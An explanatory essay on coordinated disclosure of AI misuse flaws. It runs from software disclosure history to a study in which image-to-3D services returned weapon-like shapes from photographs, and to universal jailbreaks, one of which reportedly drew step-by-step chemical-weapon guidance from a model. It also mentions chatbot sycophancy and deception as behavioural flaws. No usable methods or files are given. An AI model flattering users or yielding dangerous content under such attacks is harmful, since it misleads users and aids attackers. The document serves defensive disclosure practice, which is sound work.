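# Disclosing misuse risks to AI developers before publication: reports, deadlines, technical help and what to release

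## What disclosure to an AI developer means and where the practice came from

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker privately about a fault, and publishing the finding only after the fault is fixed or an agreed or announced deadline passes. Security researchers developed the practice for software over some thirty years. AI researchers have since adopted it for generative services, the products and programming interfaces (APIs) that produce text, images, 3D shapes or other content on request. They typically use it when they find that a service will provide something dangerous, such as a file for printing a weapon part or usable help with a cyberattack.

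Developers try to prevent such outputs with guardrails: filters on users' requests, training that makes a model refuse, and filters on the model's responses. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past these guardrails, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Some findings involve no jailbreak, because nobody built a guardrail for that request and a plain question is enough. The word *flaw* covers both situations, since it means any unsafe or unintended behaviour of an AI system, whether or not a security engineer would call it a vulnerability.

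### The parties and their choices

The names for the parties come from software security. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, did most to shape the practice of disclosure. Its *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder, who discovers a fault, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often does both. The vendor made or maintains the product, a deployer must install the fix, and a coordinator helps the others work together.

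For a generative service the vendor is the developer, and usually the deployer as well, since the model runs on the developer's own servers and users have nothing to install. Disclosure is more complicated when other companies build on the model. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on a shared reporting system for AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people reach through a website, through an API and inside other firms' products such as the code editor Cursor. When a finder gets a dangerous answer from an application, the cause may be the model's behaviour, a filter the application's maker left out, or both. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, add that the finder may not know whose model the application uses.

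The public is the last party, and a difficult one, because it includes both the people a flaw might hurt and the people who might exploit it.

A finder can publish at once, warn the developer first, or never publish. Publishing at once informs defenders and attackers at the same time. Warning the developer first creates an embargo, a period in which the people who can fix the flaw know about it and the public does not. Never publishing can mean telling nobody, or telling only the developer and leaving it to decide whether to act. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, a news report from 2000, quotes a speaker who said opinion ranged from immediate and complete disclosure to utter silence, and was drifting towards the middle.

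### How software security arrived at the deadline

In November 1988 a program called the Morris worm spread itself across the early internet. By 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT, later CERT/CC). CERT became a clearing house for vulnerability reports. It checked them, alerted the vendors, and published the details with the fix once one existed.

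In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security specialist Schneier (2001) explains that vendors had no reason to fix bugs quickly, because nothing would be published until they were ready. Many bugs went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. This frustration led to the full-disclosure movement, whose members posted complete details of bugs on mailing lists such as Bugtraq to embarrass vendors into fixing them.

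Schneier offers a still-useful way to think about the dispute, which is to graph the danger from a single vulnerability over time. The danger is near zero while nobody knows of the vulnerability, rises as word spreads, and rises again on the day of announcement. When somebody writes a tool that exploits the bug automatically, the danger rises by orders of magnitude, because people with no skill can now attack. A patch reduces the danger, though never back to zero, since many machines go unpatched. Schneier calls the area under the line the "window of exposure". Advocates of secrecy hope to shrink it by keeping the danger low, and advocates of disclosure by shortening the time the danger lasts.

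CERT/CC partly changed its position on disclosure in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would from then on publish every vulnerability a fixed number of weeks after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the bug, and later if the repair meant changing an established standard. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre reasoned that announcing bugs gratuitously may harm public safety, but that finders with no responsible route to publication often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

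Not all vendors welcomed this. A year later, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the company's case against publishing exploit details. Five worms had just caused billions of dollars of damage. Each attacked a vulnerability for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code, including its file names. Culp argued that administrators do not need to know how a bug works to install a patch. He added that publication had not spurred them to act, since few people had applied the patches, even though these had existed for as much as a year before some of the worms struck.

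Schneier replied that Culp assumed the researcher was the first to find the bug, when attackers had sometimes shared a vulnerability for months before the vendor heard of it. But he also wanted finders to notify the vendor, set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it. He thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, and he opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control. The two men disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Both accepted warning the vendor privately, but they disagreed about what should happen if the vendor does nothing and how much detail to publish.

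In a 2007 essay that called full disclosure "a damned good idea", Schneier said that software makers treat bugs as a public-relations problem because bugs mostly hurt users and cost the makers little. He argued that private warnings work only because of the threat of publication.

The experience of Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for bugs in widely used software, supports this. Its researchers had earlier tried coordinated disclosure without a deadline, and patches took too long. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that, by mid-2019, vendors had fixed 96.9% of the team's issues before the deadline and a short grace period ran out. That figure has no comparison group, and a Google team is hard to ignore, so a lone academic should expect less. Longpre and colleagues cite separate empirical work which found that disclosure greatly accelerated software vendors' patch releases.

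The deadline still caused disputes. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft software in January 2015, and flaws in Apple products less than two weeks later, before either company had patched them. Google (2015) defended the policy with a version of Schneier's argument. It said that attackers spend considerably more than defenders on finding bugs, so the most capable attackers often already know about a serious bug in a prominent product.

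Under the compromise, vendors got time and a promise from CERT/CC not to surprise them and to post their statements even when they dispute a finding. Finders got credit and a publication date that the vendor could not postpone indefinitely. They also got some legal protection because, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), following the process demonstrates good faith. Users usually heard about a bug when they could do something about it. Governments have since adopted the practice. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a disclosure process, and in July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published a joint guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

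### What is different about a generative service

Software security defines a vulnerability in terms of damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as when someone reads data they should not see, alters a system or makes it unavailable. None of this happens when a service designs a weapon part for a paying customer, and the software runs as its engineers wrote it. The harm comes from the content and falls on a third party who may never have heard of the company. Schneier's point about incentives therefore applies more strongly, since the injured person is not a customer who might leave.

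It also weakens one of the old reasons for publishing. A system administrator who learns of a bug can patch it or switch the machine off, but a member of the public who learns that an image service will draw dangerous objects has nothing to patch. *Securing AI*, an earlier policy paper from CSET at Georgetown University, urged that disclosures about machine learning do more to inform users as well as vendors. That is good advice when a company's fraud detector has a weakness. When the problem is dangerous content, the public benefits mostly indirectly, because disclosure puts pressure on developers and informs regulators and researchers, and none of those benefits obviously requires publishing a working recipe. Culp's headache comparison is more convincing here than it was for software.

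A model's outputs also vary. The same request may fail four times and succeed on the fifth, and there is no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited model. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to show how this affects what is worth reporting. The vendor learns nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may only require a small update to the training data, but a repeatable method for evading the filter is worth a report. They also consider some outputs so unacceptable that one occurrence is an issue. A working weapon design is presumably one of these, although the developer will still want to know whether it took one attempt or five hundred.

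Flaws in a model are also harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can often correct a bug in a few lines and test that it has gone. The developer of a model may have to retrain it, change its design, narrow its stated purpose or add a filter, and each of these makes the bad output less likely without necessarily eliminating it. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that such problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". AI therefore has no exact counterpart to the release of a patch, which ends an embargo in software. Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether anything has changed, because hosted services rarely show users which version they are using. A later version can also bring the old behaviour back. But hosted services avoid the problem that Culp's administrators faced, because a new filter applies to every request as soon as the developer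 switches it on.

Rival products can share a flaw because many applications run on the same few models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one model's flaw appearing in dozens of products. Separately trained models can also have the same weakness, so a jailbreak written for one may work on its competitors. A bargain between one finder and one company doesn't work well for these transferable flaws. If the finder warns one company, waits for its fix and then publishes, every other affected company learns of the problem on the same day as the attackers.

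Developers could pass reports on to each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early statement written before best practice was settled, describes a pilot with other laboratories for exchanging risks and remedies. But in 2026, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a finder send one report to many recipients, but only a few organisations were receiving reports when it launched in July, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

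Finally, some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta's Llama family is a well-known example, and many products are built on it. Later corrections do not reach the copies people already have. An embargo can still give the developer time to improve the next release and warn companies that run the current one, but it cannot lead to a full repair. Schneier had a similar situation in mind when he made his exception for systems that nobody can easily fix.

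### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Proposals to extend the software practice to AI began before chatbots were common products. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, recommended applying existing cybersecurity policy to machine learning. Cattell and colleagues thought that would not be enough. At a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society, they proposed a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, for reporting *flaws* rather than *vulnerabilities*.

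The proposal defines a flaw more narrowly than everyday usage does, as unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. The developer must state both in the model card, a document that describes the model. The intent must include measurable targets where possible, and the scope must include known problems the developer will not fix in the coming year. For example, the stated intent of an image generator might be that its pictures suit both offices and children, and don't favour one demographic group over another. Someone who gets outputs that don't meet this intent submits them with the inputs that produced them. The developer first checks that the samples show the problem reported, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card.

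Much of this resembles a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports under the company's rules. The additions are what happens around it:

- An independent panel hears appeals. It can look at confidential company data that refutes a report, and it can overrule a company that rejects a valid one.
- Software reruns the submitted samples, at first to confirm the flaw and later to catch its return in new versions.
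- A "common use" clause widens the scope when many people use a model for something its developer never listed.

Because developers write the cards, a company could declare its model unprotected and so dismiss most reports. Cattell and colleagues also note that the card for one base model from the French company Mistral was too sparse for their process. The common-use clause partly addresses this problem, as does the panel's power to decide that a harmful behaviour outside the card still warrants public disclosure. Longpre and colleagues later chose a wider definition, under which a flaw can violate an implicit policy as well as a written one. That seems the better choice for dangerous content, since few developers will have listed every object their service should not make.

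Participants tried out the proposal at the DEF CON 32 hacker convention in 2024. They received detailed model cards, filed statistically supported reports through a dedicated platform, and took disputes to an independent panel. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that the approach is feasible at scale. They also write, two years later, that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present" and is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

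### Whether AI needs its own rules

Some security people doubt that AI needs its own disclosure rules. In their view, which Piao and colleagues call outcome-oriented, it matters whether somebody violated a security property, but not how. If a command makes a system leak customer records, the vendor should fix the leak whether the attacker used a malformed database query (an SQL injection) or a cleverly worded instruction to a language model. Most companies in Piao and colleagues' study seem to agree, at least tacitly, since they have written no AI-specific rules. The companies that do mention AI are most willing to accept reports that describe which security property failed, and much less willing to accept reports labelled "jailbreak" or "harmful output".

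The argument is hard to fault for leaks and break-ins, but it doesn't extend to dangerous content, because the security properties are intact in those cases. Piao and colleagues, arguing on the sceptics' behalf, compare AI to a spell-checker. Nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the grammar of abusive messages, they argue, so perhaps the only new thing about AI is that people expect its makers to prevent more harm. But a spell-checker adds almost nothing to what an abusive writer could already do. The relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the system than with tools already available. The uplift from a service that turns a vague wish into a working object may be large or small, and each case has to be judged on evidence.

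One could keep the outcome-oriented principle and expand the list of outcomes to include "produced a usable weapon part" as well as "leaked customer data". The finder would then not need to argue about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Handling the report would still differ from handling a software bug, because the developer would have to retrain a filter, consider competitors and perhaps deal with a few million downloaded copies it cannot reach.

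## The running example: harmful objects from image-to-3D services

In May 2026 Liu and colleagues published a study of AI models that turn a photograph into a three-dimensional shape. They wanted to know whether the models would reproduce weapons and other restricted objects, and whether the guardrails on commercial services would prevent it. They had written to the developers in January.

The case combines several difficulties that set AI apart from ordinary software. A plain photograph was enough to make a model produce a dangerous shape, models from different developers had the same flaw, and some of those models were open.

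### What an image-to-3D service does

The user uploads a picture, and the service returns a 3D file that the user can turn around on screen, edit, put in a video game or send to a 3D printer. A photograph shows only one side of an object, so the model has to infer the others. Fabbaloo's *Hitem3D Shifts Image-to-3D AI Platform Toward Print-Ready Model Generation* (2026), an article from a 3D-printing news site, reports that early systems often filled in the back with a rounded lump, which made the result useless for most practical purposes. Newer models infer the hidden sides much better.

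VAST, a Chinese startup founded in 2023, runs one of the two commercial services in the study. Its product, Tripo, makes detailed, textured models from a text or image prompt in seconds, according to KrASIA's *Vast's Tripo AI brings generative AI to 3D modeling*. The version Liu and colleagues list as VAST-3D-3.0 is presumably Tripo 3.0, which GamesBeat's *Tripo 3.0 makes it easy to generate AI 3D content* describes as the engine behind the company's online studio. The Chinese internet company Tencent runs the other service and calls its 3D models Hunyuan.

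Other firms build products on these models, as they do with chatbots. Lychee Generator, for instance, uses Tripo to make its shapes. *Could AI Generators Eventually Replace 3D Model Repositories?* (Stevenson, 2026) also reports that the printer maker Bambu Lab has added an AI modelling tool to MakerWorld, its large file-sharing site, to take users from an idea to a printable design.

*Dehallu3D*, a 2026 computer-vision paper, describes models that still guess wrong and add odd holes and protrusions, which can leave a printed object malformed. According to an interview in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Software* section, a shape can look coherent on screen and still fail when the printing software processes it, for example because a wall is too thin. A convincing picture of a generated object is therefore weak evidence that the object would work.

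### Three kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues sort the dangerous outputs by how the shape does its damage.

- **Direct-use hazards** are dangerous as soon as they leave the printer. Knuckledusters are the main example. Germany bans them outright, and California bans making or possessing them.
- **Templates and components** are parts of something else, or patterns for it. This group includes restricted keys, housings for card skimmers (devices that criminals fit to cash machines to copy bank cards) and regulated firearm parts. EU law treats some firearm components, such as receivers, as firearms in their own right.
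- **Deceptive replicas** cannot fire, but they can frighten a victim or fool a security guard. The United Kingdom makes it an offence to manufacture realistic imitation firearms, and US rules require toy guns to carry visible markings.

These objects need very different levels of accuracy to be harmful. A replica only has to look right. A knuckleduster has to be roughly the right shape and reasonably strong, while a key that looks right is useless if its teeth are slightly off. A developer who reads that a service "produces dangerous objects" needs to know which kind, because the same output quality could be a serious problem for one kind and almost no problem for another.

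The study assumes an attacker with a picture of the object, a consumer 3D printer and no training in design or manufacturing. The equipment costs less than $1,000. The service provides uplift if it replaces a skill this attacker would otherwise need. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded objects that require industrial tools or expert finishing, and objects whose danger lies in chemistry, electronics or hidden mechanisms, which a photograph cannot show.

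They also included an object only if they could measure and report the results without publishing a usable file or instructions for making the object. Settling this before an experiment starts is sensible, because researchers who produce their most alarming result first may find that they can't describe it safely.

### How the researchers tested the models

The researchers expanded 114 seed images to 1,057 test images by adding versions with poorer picture quality, other viewpoints or changes that disguised the object. They tested four open models that anyone can download (TripoSG, Hunyuan-3D-2.1 and two versions of Trellis) and the two commercial services from VAST and Tencent.

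There were too many 3D shapes, thousands in all, to inspect closely by hand, so two AI models that interpret images, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL, did most of the scoring. For each shape, they received a sheet showing the original photograph and several views of the result. They scored from 1 to 5 how closely the shape matched the photograph, how well it kept the features needed for use, and how well it kept the features that make such an object harmful. The study's main claims depend on the third score, called the harmful-cue score. A 3 means an ambiguous object with a weapon-like shape that would need heavy modification, a 4 means high risk, and a 5 means a critical threat.

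Five people then rated 240 of the shapes, which came from one open model and one commercial service. Their ratings agreed moderately with the automated ones. On harmful cues, each AI scorer's rank correlation with the human average was between 0.41 and 0.59, where 1 means identical order. The raters also sometimes disagreed with each other. Their reliability on harmful cues, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 for the open model's shapes and 0.45 for the commercial service's. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the commercial shapes being more uniformly good, which leaves fewer differences to rank them by.

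That is enough to compare one model with another, but it is weaker support for a claim about any single object. The scoring instructions may also have pushed marks up, because they named the intended object and said that the shapes came from potentially harmful concepts. Although they told scorers to mark only the geometry, a person who has just read "knuckleduster" will probably see one more readily, and an AI scorer may do the same.

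### What they found

On the unaltered images, the six models' average harmful-cue scores ranged from 2.86 to 3.36. Liu and colleagues also took the higher of the two scorers' marks for each shape, to miss fewer dangerous ones, which gave a range of 3.12 to 3.66. On both measures, the typical output falls around "ambiguous" or somewhat above it. Firearms and hand-held weapons scored highest, close to 4. Keys and skimmer parts scored a little lower because they depend on fine detail that the models tend to smooth away. The toy and science-fiction guns that the researchers included as a harmless comparison correctly scored lower.

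Newer models generally produced more harmful shapes than older ones. The differences across the six were far too large to be chance, but the gap between the best open model and the highest-scoring commercial service was only 0.15 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but it suggests that even if both companies had perfect filters, a determined person could download a comparable tool.

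The altered images usually produced shapes that matched the original object less closely, while the harmful-cue score fell by less or did not measurably fall. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fill in dangerous features from what they learned in training. That is plausible, and worrying for objects where any example of the type will do. For keys it is almost reassuring, because a key whose details come from training rather than from the original key will not open a particular lock.

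The commercial guardrails flagged almost nothing. Neither service flagged any of the unaltered images, and VAST's service rejected three of the altered ones for breaking its content policy. Those three were the only flagged requests in the study, which reports the rate as 0.28%. Even these rejections look like accidents, because the service had accepted clear photographs of the same objects and rejected only lower-quality versions. A filter that recognised the objects would be more likely to reject the clear photographs.

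The filters were most likely designed to catch other kinds of content. Mango3D's *NSFW Content Policy*, which sets the rules for Lychee Generator, lists nudity, pornography, gore, hate speech and anything that breaks Tripo's own terms, but it does not name weapons. A photograph of a key or a knuckleduster contains nothing obscene or bloody, and the standard image filters that Liu and colleagues tried missed most such pictures too. But an outsider can't tell from an accepted request whether a company had a weapons filter that failed or had never built one. The company knows, so this is one of the first things a finder might ask it.

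### What the results do not show

The study does not show that these services produce finished weapons. The harmful-cue score measures what a shape looks like from several angles, which can be only loosely related to whether the object works. To check the scorers, the researchers took twelve high-scoring shapes and deliberately spoiled the features that made each one dangerous. The average score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 after mild damage and to 3.19 after severe damage. One knuckleduster's score dropped from 5 to 2. But the severely damaged shapes still averaged about as much as the models' ordinary outputs, so an object that does nothing can still score about 3.

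The printing tests address the real question more directly, but on a much smaller scale. Liu and colleagues printed ten objects in ordinary plastic on one type of consumer printer. They chose the ten from VAST's highest-scoring outputs, so these show roughly the worst that the service produced and are weak evidence about the average.

The results varied by category. The hand-held weapons fitted an adult hand and could pierce cardboard, which supports the claim that they could injure someone. A printed key for luggage locks slid into the lock but was too weak to turn it, although a metal copy based on the print opened it. This is the study's best evidence that a weak print can still be useful as a template, but it comes from a single key whose design had already leaked to the public. The replica handguns had convincing overall proportions, and the researchers judged them nearly indistinguishable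 from real ones in dim light, but they do not describe testing this with strangers.

The researchers only measured the firearm part. They concluded that it could serve as a template, but one of the two dimensions they report was off by about a quarter, and nobody tried the part in a gun, for good legal and ethical reasons. The most alarming item on the list therefore has the weakest evidence, and anyone who repeats the finding should describe the object as a shape that resembles the part.

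Liu and colleagues also state that their collection of images is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often people misuse these services in practice. They chose the objects for being dangerous, so the share of harmful outputs in the experiment doesn't show what share of the pictures VAST's customers upload would lead to harmful outputs.

None of this weakens the case for telling the developers. The best-supported finding is that the services accepted photographs of restricted objects and returned shapes, and a company can confirm this in an afternoon with its own pictures. It is less certain how much the shapes would help a criminal, but that affects the urgency of the problem more than whether the company should hear about it.

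### Legal advice and laboratory precautions

Before printing anything, the researchers asked lawyers to confirm that the work fell within the applicable research exemptions. They made the objects under supervision, used them only for measurement and testing, and destroyed them when the experiments ended. They did not try to open any lock or enter any property without permission. They measured the firearm part and the skimmer housing and checked their fit, but did not use either.

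The order matters because making or possessing some of these objects is a crime in some countries, and good intentions may be no defence once the object exists. The exemptions also apply only in certain places, and sometimes only to certain institutions. A university team with a lawyer's opinion may be legally protected when an independent researcher doing the same work at home is not, and neither can assume that the advice given to Liu and colleagues applies to them.

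The researchers destroyed the prints. They also decided not to release the digital files, from which anybody could print more.

### The notice to the developers

On 21 January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported their findings to VAST, Tencent and maintainers of the open-source models. They sent a summary of the risks and offered technical help with stronger guardrails. They were still waiting for a response when they submitted the paper.

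The paper's two-sentence disclosure statement gives the date, which many such statements omit. It also shows that the researchers approached both companies and the open-source side together, which was the right choice for a transferable flaw. The statement does not name the channel they used, the individual maintainers they wrote to, or any deadline they set. A reader cannot tell whether the message reached a security team or a general inbox, and so does not know what the lack of a reply means.

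Academic rules partly explain statements of this kind. ACM CCS, one of the leading computer-security conferences, requires a separate ethics section in any 2026 submission that raises ethical concerns. Its *Call for Papers* lists responsible disclosure (an older term for coordinated disclosure) as one way to reduce harm, and states that approval from an ethics board is not always required and not always enough. Liu and colleagues' paper has such a section, though that does not show where they submitted it.

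As of early December 2026, the paper was not known to have been accepted at a conference, and neither VAST nor Tencent was known to have responded publicly. Either company may have replied privately or changed its filters without announcing it. The 0.28% figure applies to the services as they were when the researchers tested them, so anyone citing it as current for Tripo or Hunyuan would first need to rerun the test.

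## Deciding whether to warn the developer first, and who else to tell

Liu and colleagues wrote to the developers about four months before their paper came out. Telling developers first seems the obvious choice for a finding about weapons, but it does not suit every finding. An embargo keeps users uninformed as well as attackers, so it is justified only if somebody does something useful in the meantime.

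A finder can work through the decision with four questions:

1. Could the finding cause harm soon after it becomes public? What counts here is the harm that publication would add, which may be small even when the flaw itself is serious.
2. Does a feasible fix exist?
3. Will the developer probably use the time to make it?
4. Does secrecy protect users, or does it keep them from choosing a safer product?

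Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because if publication would add no harm, there is little reason to wait, whatever the other answers are. If it would add harm but nobody can fix the flaw, waiting achieves little, and the finder should consider which details to leave out.

A finder who sees no need for an embargo can still send the developer a draft before publication. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, shares its reports in advance so that developers can point out confidential business information, which takes far less time than fixing the problem.

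### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has an August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that covers all four questions but arranges them differently. Transluce first sorts each finding into one of two categories.

Transluce defines a *security vulnerability* as a reproducible weakness that is widely agreed to be undesirable and has a specific technical fix the developer could feasibly make. Malicious actors must also be able to exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and gain meaningful uplift from doing so. Most such weaknesses are traditional ones that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of weak safeguards, namely those that involve high-priority dangers such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and those that apply broadly enough to serve such purposes, such as universal jailbreaks.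 It generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and the public later, normally within 60 days.

*Behavioural flaws* are most of what Transluce studies. Its examples include sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering its users), deception, manipulation, hate speech, harm to users' mental health and the sexual grooming of minors. The categories do not rank findings by seriousness, as the last example shows. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose a behavioural flaw and whether to warn the developer, weighing the last three questions in the list above. It might skip the warning if the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem that no company can mitigate soon, or if publicity would help consumers pick safer products without much helping anyone malicious.

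Several exceptions apply to both categories. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as specific details for making chemical or biological weapons, and it may tell the developer more than the public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government site, recommends a similar approach, which it calls "selective disclosure". Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts, even from the developer, so that it can later check whether a fix works on examples the developer has never seen.

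Another exception lets Transluce give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour (a promise not to act against good-faith researchers), or that has a pattern of retaliating against them. This is understandable, since a warning gives such a company time to consult its lawyers. Read literally, though, the exception could cover much of the industry. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, if they have such programmes at all. Skipping the warning also puts other people at risk, because most victims of a dangerous method don't run the company. A finder who fears retaliation would do better to send the report through a coordinator, or to publish without the method.

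The exception for binding agreements is the hardest to judge from outside. Evaluators with privileged access to a model often sign a contract, which may include an NDA. Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as such a contract allows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how a contract can limit what an evaluator publishes, though the assessment was not about misuse. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing.

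An evaluator who might find a dangerous flaw also needs permission to warn other affected companies, and should ask for it before signing an agreement.

### Requirement 5.4 of the AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. As Transluce describes it, 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during their evaluations. Transluce doesn't mention any deadline or list of recipients that such a policy must contain, so it probably created the two categories itself.

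Agreement between the policy and the standard is also less reassuring because Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. However, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter with more than a hundred signatories, cites METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the standard alongside Transluce. The letter also asks companies to limit the scope of NDAs and protect evaluators from retaliation, changes that would make two of Transluce's exceptions less necessary.

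In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. For example, the checklist covers staff who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not those who recently left it or are discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with companies' power to grant or refuse future access. These objections affect 5.4, though they are not aimed at it. When an evaluator decides case by case whether to tell the public about a flaw, anyone involved who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to favour a long, quiet embargo. A published policy helps a little, because outsiders can check the decision against it.

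### Three findings

A universal jailbreak is the clearest case for warning the developer first. Publishing the method would let anyone use it, even without technical skill, and knowing it would not help ordinary users protect themselves. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so by default it notifies the developer.

Developers and researchers disagree about whether a fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They quote Google's contrary view that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides are probably partly right, because a developer can often stop one method, or a family of similar methods, while the model stays vulnerable to others. Research by one of the two researchers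 found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. An embargo can therefore remove a working attack, but it will not make the model safe from the next one. Other people can combine the same public techniques, so the finder should not assume that the attack will stay secret for long.

The developer may also ignore the warning. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Being ignored does not make the method safer to publish, but a finder can announce that the jailbreak exists and which company's model it affects while keeping the wording private.

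Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot flatters its users. This can do harm, such as when it praises somebody's plan to stop taking a medicine, but publishing the finding gives an attacker almost nothing. An embargo would have no obvious end, because the developer can retrain the model to agree less readily, but nobody can say exactly how much agreement is too much. Meanwhile, people choosing between chatbots wouldn't know about a reason to prefer a competitor. The researcher should publish when the work is ready, perhaps after giving the company a few days to point out mistakes.

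The image-to-3D result is harder to classify. Most people would agree that a service should not make knuckledusters for customers in Germany, where they are illegal, but a replica pistol may be a film prop. The uplift is plausible for hand-held weapons and unproven for the firearm part. The fix is the most difficult condition, because customers pay these services to reproduce whatever is in the picture. This is an example of what Piao and colleagues describe in their paper's title, abuse risks that are "often inherent to product features". VAST and Tencent could probably filter out photographs of knuckledusters fairly easily, but it would be harder to tell a restricted key from an ordinary one, or a realistic replica from a toy. Filters on a company's servers also have no effect on the open models.

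On a strict reading, the result is not a security vulnerability, so Transluce treats warning the developer as optional, as it does for flattery. This classification is odd for a service that helps people print weapons. It arises because Transluce defines a security vulnerability partly by whether a fix exists, so the presumption in favor of warning the developer is weaker for a danger without a fix than for an equally serious danger with one.

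This makes some sense, because an embargo is meant to allow time for a repair. If no repair is possible, the finder can protect people only by leaving things out of the publication. Transluce's exception for dangerous information allows for that and specifically mentions systems that nobody can feasibly patch. The policy as a whole therefore handles unfixable dangers sensibly, but a finder who reads only the two definitions will miss this.

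The answers to the case-by-case questions also support warning VAST and Tencent. Both companies can make at least a partial fix and apply it to every customer at once. Secrecy does users little harm, because hardly anybody chooses a 3D service for its refusal to make weapons. Liu and colleagues could not have known in January whether either company would use the time, and when that is unknown, it seems reasonable to give the company the chance.

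A researcher can report a universal jailbreak and keep the method secret, but the method here is to upload a photograph, so anyone who reads a one-sentence summary knows how to do it. The developers therefore need to hear about it before even the summary appears. But a curious customer could discover the same thing in five minutes, so an embargo protects the public only from people who would not have thought of trying. That is a reason to warn the companies but not to wait for them indefinitely.

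### Other people to tell

Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who report a flaw tell one developer and leave out other affected firms. They propose a central body that could pass reports on to data providers, developers, the hubs and services that host models, makers of applications, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A finder can keep the list short by asking whether each recipient could do something about the flaw that the developer cannot or will not do.

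Researchers can usually warn rival developers too, if they have the same flaw. Transluce allows itself to tell other developers, and other platforms that host the affected system, when it reasonably believes that a security vulnerability transfers. Not requiring proof is sensible, since testing every competitor's product takes time and may break some of their terms of use. Liu and colleagues tested two commercial services, but there are others, such as Hitem3D. A researcher could send an untested company a short note saying that similar services accept photographs of restricted objects and suggesting that it try a few pictures of its own. The note should not claim that the company's service has the flaw.

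It is best to send all these notices on the same day, with the same planned publication date. Otherwise the company that hears last has the least time to respond, through no fault of its own.

The finder should also send them before accepting any one company's conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the NDAs covering OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties do not clearly permit a participant to report a transferable jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does permit it. But CyberScoop reports that the company's disclosure policy for ordinary security research asks finders not to tell third parties about a vulnerability without "notice" from the company. Someone who reports to one developer before reading its terms may have already agreed not to warn the others.

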